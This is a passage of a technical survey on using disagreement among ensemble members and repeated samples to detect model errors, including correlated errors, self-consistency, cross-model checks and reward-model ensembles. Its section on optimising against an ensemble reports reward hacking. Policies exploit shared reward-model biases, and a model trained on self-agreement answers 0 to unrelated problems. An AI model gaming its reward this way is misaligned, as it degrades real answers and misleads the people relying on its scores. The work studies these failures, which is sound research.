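| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | −31% | −42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | −30% | −45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | −24% | −47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | −37% | −53% |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | −17% | −32% |

Larger models therefore disagree less, but disagreement accounts for a slowly growing share of the error that remains. If it accounted for 20% of the reducible loss at one size, it would account for about 23% at ten times that size, given the exponents in the first row.

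The exponents for the shared part, unlike those for the visible part, depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows exactly. The shared part is whatever remains after pooling. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute it largely to the limits of the model family, but ensemble members trained on the same text also share the gaps in that text, and the measurement does not separate the two causes.

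Among the larger public models, disagreement still ranked individual passages by their estimated reducible loss better than a single model's entropy did. The estimate used a stronger model in place of the truth, so it leaves out any error that the stronger model shares.

### The same training procedure

If several rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the ensemble members learn. A simple linear model shows how this can produce a shared error. Its inputs are an animal's colour, which is +3 for black and −3 for white, and its nose shape, which is +1 for a dog's nose and −1 for a cat's. Colour has the larger values because it is the more prominent cue. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and it is trained to give dogs a score of +1 and cats −1.

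A weight of 1 on the nose alone works perfectly for black dogs and white cats, and so does a weight of 1/3 on colour alone. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If it starts from zero, it instead reaches 0.3 for colour and 0.1 for the nose, because colour is the larger number and has more influence on each step. A white dog then scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, which means "cat".

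In an ensemble, the members start from random weights with standard deviation α instead of from zero. Their scores for the white dog then vary around −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9α. Practically every member predicts "cat" if α is 0.1, but about a third predict "dog" if α is 1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from α, which is a setting of the training procedure.

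The standard deviation in this example follows from a theorem by Young. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels, and gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error. Training then changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values, which have standard deviation α. For an input x, let r be the length of the part of x in those other directions. The variance of the members' predictions is exactly α²r². If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ²r². The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. In Young's experiments, ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training examples matched the formula with a median error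 of 1.9%.

The theorem is a strong argument against using disagreement to measure uncertainty, but a weaker one against using it to rank inputs, because both expressions contain r² and so rank the inputs in the same order. Even when α is 0.1, the variance is higher for the white dog than for black dogs and white cats, where it is zero. But the vote is still unanimous, and in a real network other sources of variation could easily hide such a small difference in variance.

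Young's other theorem is about disagreement that disappears. It concerns predictors trained on many related tasks, such as models that learn a new task from examples in their input. It makes three assumptions:

- The model family contains the best possible predictor for the available data, and only this predictor minimises the expected loss.
- With enough training, every random seed leads to that predictor.
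- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero if all members make the same prediction.

Disagreement then falls to zero as training continues, however many members there are, while the uncertainty about the task stays the same. In the two-region problem, J differs from task to task, so each member learns to predict 50–50 in region 1. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, trained on a version in which 10% of the labels in region 1 were wrong. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensembles' BALD score fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The score would have matched the true value if half the members had predicted 0.9 and the other half 0.1, as samples from a Bayesian posterior would.

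Total entropy would still flag the input, but BALD counts the missing knowledge as noise that no label could reduce. Young regards the two theorems as opposite extremes, with practical ensembles somewhere in between.

### Members that share part of their training

Training a large model several times from the beginning is expensive. One cheaper method is *late branching*: train one model part of the way, then continue several copies with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models and compared the spread with that of fully independent runs. If a fraction s of the training is common to all members, the share of the spread that is lost is roughly 0.857 × s^0.445. This gives:

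| Share of training in common | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 82% |

The loss is steep at the beginning, so even a short common start removes a noticeable part of the disagreement.

LoRA takes even less compute. It keeps a finished model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each ensemble member. Pairs of LoRA members had a quarter to a half of the spread of full copies that branched from the same point, 62.5% of the way through training. According to the formula, such copies keep about 30% of the spread between independently trained models, so the LoRA pairs keep very roughly 8% to 15%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect a similar limitation for methods that sample variations around a single trained network.

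Low disagreement is thus much weaker evidence of a correct answer if the members are fine-tuned copies of one model. Disagreement can still reveal an error that arose during fine-tuning, but an error from shared training is likely to appear in every copy. A developer with a limited budget would probably learn more from two independent models than from ten fine-tuned copies of one. Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) found good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification, but they compared them with other ensembles built on one pretrained network, not with independently pretrained ones.

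### Disagreement in larger models

Averaging also reduces disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average prediction as a single member. As the groups grew from one classifier to twelve, the disagreement between them collapsed. If predictions vary independently around a common mean, an average of eight has one eighth of the variance of a single prediction. The classifiers within each group still differ, but comparing the group averages no longer shows those differences. As the groups grew, disagreement also became somewhat worse at separating CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

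Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because it averages over many internal units. Among ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits, those with wider networks had lower BALD scores at about the same accuracy. Kirsch then took one wide network and learned ten *masks*, each keeping a different part of its weights and switching off the rest. The ten partial networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide ones. Kirsch says this result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

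In the digit experiment, disagreement collapsed as the models got wider, but the ensembles became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so the collapse did not always damage the signal. The ranking depends on whether disagreement falls more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. But because disagreement is lower overall, a threshold chosen for a small model may miss nearly all the unfamiliar inputs in a larger one, even if the ranking is just as good.

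### Forcing the members to differ

One way to try to reduce shared mistakes is to reward an ensemble's members for disagreeing during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) with 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four training objectives that could encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ordinary networks was 71.5% accurate, and strongly encouraging disagreement lowered this to 70.2%.

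Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of confident, correct predictions. Suppose two members both give the right class a probability of 0.98. For them to disagree, at least one must change its probability, usually to a lower one. If one member falls to 0.60, the average falls to 0.79 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.24 nats. If both members instead give the right class 0.3, they can move to 0.1 and 0.5 without changing the average. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, so disagreement can raise the loss more for ensembles of large networks.

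The training objective would need information about which predictions will be wrong to create disagreement only on those. Abe and colleagues found that most of the additional disagreement was on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. They mainly measured the quality of the averaged prediction rather than the ability to find errors, but the result matters for finding errors too, because reviewers who follow disagreement would waste time checking correct predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found much the same in language models, where a penalty on similarity increased the spread at every model size, mainly by making the individual members worse.

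Differences between members are more useful when they don't make the members worse. When Abe and colleagues combined networks of different designs but similar accuracy, the mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. This gain was small compared with the gain from using stronger networks, even though the stronger networks agreed more. Strong, similar members are therefore the better choice for accuracy, but there is a reasonable case for adding a different design to find blind spots, even if it does little for average accuracy.

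### How often members fail together

Ensemble members do often fail differently. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (Lee, 2026) compared 12 pretrained classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They came from three families: convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image; vision transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another; and networks built from simpler fully connected layers. Their mean accuracy was around 80%, and models agreed more within a family than across families.

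At least one of the 12 models was right on 92.65% of the images, so all of them failed on about 7.4%. If 12 models each had a 20% error rate and erred independently, they would all fail on about four images in a billion. Still, a model that is wrong on 20% of the images makes only about 37% of its errors on images where all the others fail too. For the other 63% of its errors, at least one other model is right, so comparing the models' answers can in principle reveal the error.

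Lee also sorted the images by disagreement and compared the highest fifth with the lowest. Every model failed on about 10% of the images in the highest fifth and 1.4% of those in the lowest. Lee concludes that the models tend to fail in different ways even when all of them fail, but this conclusion relies on a separate count that conflicts with the first, giving 1.0% instead of about 10%.

Errors on which the models agree matter most for blind spots. On 2,271 images, or 4.54%, at least 80% of the models agreed on a label other than the official one, with an average confidence of 0.6 or more. Lee treats these images as candidates for labelling errors. Some contain several objects, and others show classes that look almost alike, so the number of real shared errors must be lower, and finding it would require a manual check.

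Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 of them from eight families and found that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, because models in the same family shared errors. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong but the best single model was right. A reviewer who looks for any dissent could still find these errors.

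### Optimising against an ensemble

Shared errors become more serious when someone searches for inputs that the ensemble rates highly, as developers do when they train language models. They train a *reward model* on human judgements of which answers are better, then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score well. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. An ensemble of reward models should help, since the other members may not make the same error when one scores a bad answer too highly.

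For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models per task and size. On a summarisation task, the 25 largest models matched human preferences about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated each other's choices, as expected given that they share most of their training.

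Ensembles improved the results. Eisenstein and colleagues generated many summaries, kept the highest-scoring one, and had a larger reward model compare it with a summary from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning and used a separate language model as judge, they found more reward hacking.

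The trained policies drifted towards answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. When the reward was for helpfulness, about half the answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. When the reward was for summary quality, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

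Newer experiments show the same failure with language models as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against several evaluators at once and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the policy had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

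Training can also reward agreement itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small language model that was rewarded for giving the most common answer among its own samples. Late in training, it gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems. On one chemistry problem, it answered 0 even though its working had reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams. The answer 0 earned the full reward because all the samples could agree on it.

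Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics behind this. In the simplest version, each judge's error is the sum of a shared error c and an individual error u, all independent of one another. For J judges with equally large individual errors:

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. Take a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 4:

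| Judges | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 3.96 |

If the shared variance rose from 1 to 9, every number in the middle column would rise by 8 and the last column would stay the same.

A search then favors answers that the remaining error overrates. If the policy proposes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest score, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer is overrated by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v is the variance of the ensemble average's error. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With the numbers above and 16 answers, the bound is 5.3 points for one judge and 2.4 for a hundred. Adding more judges cannot lower it below about 2.35. With 1,024 answers, the bound for a hundred judges rises to 3.8.

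*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain from training against a substitute reward carries over to the true reward if the two are close on the original model's answers, and uses this to explain why averaging an ensemble helps. Averaging brings the substitute closer to the true reward only to the extent that the members' errors cancel, and shared errors don't cancel.

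No analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure the error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers were two points better and the judges made no error. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that measuring the shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions. A single outside judge is not quite enough, because random errors in its scores look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. They recommend two outside sources that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the answer exactly and a language model from outside the ensemble.

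## When language models agree on a wrong answer

A language model normally samples its answers at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can therefore look for disagreement among repeated answers from one model as well as between models. Neither comparison reveals an error that all the answers share, and how often such errors occur is disputed.

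### Comparing ten answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Australia's parliament sat in 1920. The correct answer is Melbourne, because parliament did not move to Canberra until 1927. The model answers "Canberra" four times, "It sat in Canberra" twice, "In Canberra" once, "Melbourne" twice and "Sydney" once.

*Self-consistency* is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Seven of the ten samples give the wrong answer, Canberra, so self-consistency is 0.7.

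*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. Here the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.80 nats. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.47 nats, even though each city's share of the answers is the same.

There are several ways to group the answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) puts two answers together if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar lists. It also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

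*Cross-model disagreement* compares the model's answers with those of other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define three quantities:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

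cross-model term = total disagreement − own disagreement

They measure similarity in meaning on a continuous scale. In this simplified example, similarity is 1 if two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise. The table compares ten answers from the model with ten from one other model.

| Model's answers | Other model's answers | Own disagreement | Total disagreement | Cross-model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
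| 7 Canberra, 2 Melbourne, 1 Sydney | 10 Melbourne | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 7 Canberra, 2 Melbourne, 1 Sydney | 10 Canberra | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 10 Canberra | 10 Melbourne | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 Canberra | 10 Canberra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's own disagreement of 0.46 is the chance that two random draws from its ten answers name different cities, which is 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). In the last two rows, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. The error shows up in the cross-model term only in the third row.

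### How well repeated answers predict correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency using 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

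Agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct. The rank correlation (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one) ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correlation on GPQA | Correlation on AIME | GPQA entries with at least 80% agreement | Share of those with a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
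| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.47 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.35 | 0.52 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.38 | 0.58 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement among its own answers, but it was no more accurate on GPQA than GPT-4.1 mini. Its majority answer was right on 48% of all entries and on 52% of those with at least 80% agreement, so high agreement was almost no evidence of a correct answer. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

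Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Repeating a question in the same form can't reveal this instability, so it is better to vary the form as well.

These models are old. Ding repeated part of the test with versions dated April 2025 and found the same overconfidence, but much stronger models have since replaced those versions. A smaller check used 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each from three newer Anthropic models. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was again the most consistent but not the most accurate, though it trailed Sonnet by only about two questions.

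All these error rates are high for GPQA. In a separate test, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that the best model answered 91% of 79 GPQA questions correctly in multiple-choice form. The audit's choice of questions and its prompts may therefore have raised its error rates. Ding also suspects that a few of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The 48% is best read as a warning about one older model, not as a general error rate for confident answers.

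Semantic entropy has the same weakness. Its developers designed it to detect *confabulations*, arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) notes that it was never meant to catch an error the model repeats with high probability. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. The score is probably low because models learn these misconceptions from human text and state them confidently.

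*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations (false statements) on a reading-comprehension test. The paper's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. That can help only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, which is doubtful for a misconception it has learned well.

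Self-consistency is more useful for saving computation. In a simulation with the recorded samples, Ding stopped sampling once the answers converged. This took 60% fewer samples and did not change the error rate of the majority answer.

### What a second model adds

Hamidieh and colleagues tested cross-model disagreement on these repeated errors. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of answers.

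Among the 5% of answers on which a model disagreed with itself least, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The term became less useful as the model's disagreement with itself rose, because the other models' answers then varied for right and wrong answers alike. This contradicts earlier methods that trusted a model when it was consistent and consulted a second one only when it was not, since a second model is evidently most useful when the first seems sure.

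Averaged over the five models, total disagreement detected errors better than own disagreement on every task. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains are useful, but the signals are still far from reliable, and both models are now old.

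The cross-model term alone worked worse than own disagreement or total disagreement. When Hamidieh and colleagues let the models skip the 20% of trivia questions that scored highest on each measure, accuracy on the rest was 61.8% with the cross-model term, 69.0% with own disagreement and 70.2% with total disagreement.

The gains were smallest where a question has many good answers or where the models' knowledge differs. Two correct summaries of a text can differ widely, so disagreement does not imply an error. The signal works best when the models give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. The cross-model term had a higher AUROC on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks). The gains were also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but shared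 misconceptions would have the same effect.

A version that takes less compute has the second model score the first model's answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana found that this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on three tests of knowledge and mathematics. Detection was more accurate when the second model also wrote an answer, but this took ten to a hundred times as much compute. The second model only had to be different from the first on multiple-choice questions, but a stronger one helped on open questions about facts.

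### How often models share an error

Larger studies of model errors seem at first to contradict these results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public comparison of models, pairs agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another public leaderboard, pairs agreed in 42% of these cases, compared with 13% for random choices.

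Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This makes one strong model less useful for checking another. Models also generally disagree less as they grow, which adds to the problem.

These rates don't directly measure how alike the models are, for two reasons. First, the comparison with random choice assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Question writers usually try to include a plausible wrong answer, so even unrelated models should choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Second, when the answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions probably make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

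*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. If nearly all models agree on an answer that the key rejects, a reviewer should check the key first.

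Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong answers as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the 90.5% that the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got right.

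Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus cannot make the answers more reliable, which is a broader claim than their figures seem to support. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, which was right on about 75% of the questions. It lost to the best model partly because it gave the weakest models, which were right on less than 60%, the same weight as the strongest.

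To correct for errors that models of the same family share, Bugaud gave each family a single vote. Five of the 17 models, which answered questions about images, came from one family. On one benchmark, the change corrected the ensemble's answers to 26% of the questions on which the best model had been right but outvoted. But a refined version lowered accuracy on another benchmark, which required reading text in images, because it took votes away from the family that was best at reading.

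Unanimous errors can also be dangerous. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested ensembles of three models on medical questions and found that many of the ensembles' high-risk errors were unanimous.

### Why disagreement helps when voting does not

The two sets of findings are compatible because they are about different things. Kim and Manrique and their colleagues looked only at questions that several models got wrong. But when one model is wrong, a second may well be right, and its usefulness for finding the first model's errors depends on how often it repeats them.

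Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the second is also wrong on 120 of the first model's 200 errors, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. If the two models pick the same wrong option in 87% of those 120 cases, they agree on 104 of the first model's errors and disagree on the other 96. The second model also makes 80 errors on questions that the first gets right.

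| | First model wrong | First model right |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 96 | 80 |
| The models agree | 104 | 720 |

A reviewer who checks the 176 disagreements finds 96 errors, whereas 176 random questions would contain about 35. So disagreement is a good signal of error even when the models' errors are strongly correlated. But the 824 questions on which the models agree contain 104 errors, more than half of the total.

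*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. It reports a translation task in which the first wrong output that had been accepted with no sign of error was discovered because a second model, tried only because of cost, disagreed with it.

Voting corrects an error only if the right answer gets the most votes, but a single dissenting model is enough to flag one. In the Colombian test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 29 of the 305 questions, and at least one other model was right on 24 of these. Finding those 24 this way would be tedious, though, because some models were right and others wrong on 205 questions. A random 205 questions would contain 19 or 20 of the 29 errors on average. Fifteen models of very different quality disagree too often for a single dissenting answer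 to mean much. Counting the dissenting models, or using fewer models that are all strong, would probably work better.

### When wrong answers concentrate on one option

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state when high agreement can be misleading. Suppose a model answers a question many times. Let p be the share of correct answers and β the share of the most common wrong answer. If β is larger than p, the majority answer is wrong and the agreement equals β. Agreement on a wrong answer can therefore be high only if that single answer accounts for most of the samples.

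Suppose a model is right 30% of the time. If all its wrong answers are the same, the most common answer is wrong and agreement is 0.7. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over seven options, each gets 10%, so the correct answer is the most common and agreement is 0.3. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but agreement is higher when the most common answer is wrong.

This leads to a threshold. The wrong answers together have a share of 1 − p. Suppose that no single wrong answer ever takes more than 1/L of that share. Then

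β ≤ (1 − p)/L ≤ 1/L

A majority answer with agreement above 1/L is therefore always correct. If the wrong answers always spread equally over at least two options, L is 2 and the threshold is one half. If they can all fall on one option, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees a correct answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured L with three image-reading models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked the models about charts that a program had drawn from known data, so the correct answers were exact. On the questions where the majority was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds between 0.67 and 0.75. In half of these cases, the wrong answers were more concentrated than at the median, so a threshold based on the median would not exclude them. Measuring L also requires correct answers, so a developer has to measure it on labelled questions and hope that it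 stays the same on new ones.

The condition may explain why, for every model and prompt in Ding's results, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, while an AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers, so errors can be spread over far more answers. Ding notes that the confident errors on AIME often had no single stable wrong number.

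With few samples, the measured agreement is also too high on average, because chance partly determines which answer is most common. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, two samples match half the time, and the expected self-consistency is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The share of matching pairs among the samples doesn't have this bias. Its expected value here is 0.5, the true chance that two answers match.

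Varying the question in ways that should not change the answer helps. Khanbayov and Kurban drew each chart in eight styles and compared the model's answers. This detected errors better than sampling eight answers from one unchanged chart, with an AUROC about 0.10 higher. Most of the effect came from switching between two plotting programs, and changing colours or fonts made little difference. Like Ding's shuffled options, the redrawn charts can make the model's answers disagree when an error depends on the form of the question, but not when the model makes the same error in every version.

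Training a model to agree with itself can make it repeat the same wrong answers more often. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers. On types of chart it had not seen in training, its agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. A developer who monitored only agreement would have mistaken this for an improvement.

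### When every model is wrong

Models can also all be wrong without agreeing on an answer. Chen measured how often this happens using 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21 providers, though some tests used fewer models.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 4.4% |
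| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% |
| GPQA, no options given | not stated | 79 | 12.7% |

This rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. If all models are wrong on 5.2% of the questions, no vote or selection rule can be right on more than 94.8%. The rates are rough estimates because they are based on few cases, from 5 questions in the programming test to 17 in MATH-500.

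When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. When dozens of models choose from only four options, at least one will nearly always guess correctly. An all-wrong rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any of the models could answer the questions without guessing.

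Disagreement can still flag a question that every model gets wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Open-ended questions may therefore make voting harder but errors easier to detect. Chen's rates don't show whether this is true, because they count wrong answers whether or not they match.

Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, averaged over all pairs. Chen proves that this number does not determine how often three or more models fail together. A small example with three models, A, B and C, and four questions shows why:

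| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in case 1 | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Wrong in case 2 | A | B | C | A, B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same. But all three models fail together on one of the four questions in case 2 and on none in case 1.

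A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the MATH-500 questions, less than half of the observed 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for two models and became worse as Chen added more. Chen's explanation is that there are some questions that all models get wrong. If 5% of questions are like this, adding models cannot reduce the all-wrong rate below 5%. Measuring the rate requires labelling a sample of questions and checking every model's answers.

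The same test supports choosing different models of similar accuracy. When Chen combined three models at random from a pool of 15, their majority vote on hard questions was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one. When the models were similar in accuracy, a vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one.

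### Errors that cancel in a comparison

Some shared errors disappear when the task is to compare two things. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied this with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, that estimated how people in 12 countries had answered 60 real opinion survey questions. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points and left out cases that the data could not settle. Disagreement between the models detected wrong estimates with an AUROC of 0.71 for the share of people in one country who chose an answer, and 0.87 for the difference in that share between two countries.

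Suppose that 40% of Germans and 30% of French people agree with a statement, but every model overstates agreement by 20 points, estimating 60% and 50%. Comparing the models doesn't reveal the error because they all give the same estimates. The estimated difference between the two groups is still correct at 10 points, because the bias is the same for both and cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

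Zerhoudi found that about 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all the models, and that 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. The constant part cancels out when countries are compared, leaving shared error equal to about 21% of the original variance. For single estimates, the shared error, which disagreement can't detect, is therefore larger than the 42% on which the models differ, but for comparisons it is probably smaller.

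An experiment confirmed that the constant part was real and that disagreement between models does not reveal it. Zerhoudi used the true survey results from seven countries to estimate the bias on each question, then subtracted that bias from the estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement between models did not change.

The spread of a model's own repeated estimates again predicted its errors poorly. For five of the six models, the AUROC for detecting errors in comparisons was 0.51 to 0.58 using this spread and 0.75 to 0.80 using disagreement with the other models.

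The same cancellation should help with judges that all overrate long answers, if they compare two answers of equal length. It doesn't help if the bias affects only one side. Many errors remained even in the survey comparisons, which were a favourable case. When Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents, the share of wrong estimates among the rest fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

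## Choosing which inputs to label

A reviewer who checks disputed predictions corrects them one at a time. In *active learning*, developers also retrain the model on the new labels, so the best input to label is the one whose label should improve the model most. The model may already be right about that input, so a rule that works well for training can be poor at finding errors.

### The active-learning cycle

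Active learning exists because labels can be expensive. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites an average price of $6.40 in 2021 for accurately outlining the contents of one image. The oracle first labels a small starting set, often chosen at random, and the developers train a first model on it. In each round, the acquisition function scores the inputs in the pool, and the oracle labels the input or batch of inputs with the best scores. The developers add these to the training set, retrain the model and repeat the process until the budget runs out or another stopping rule applies.

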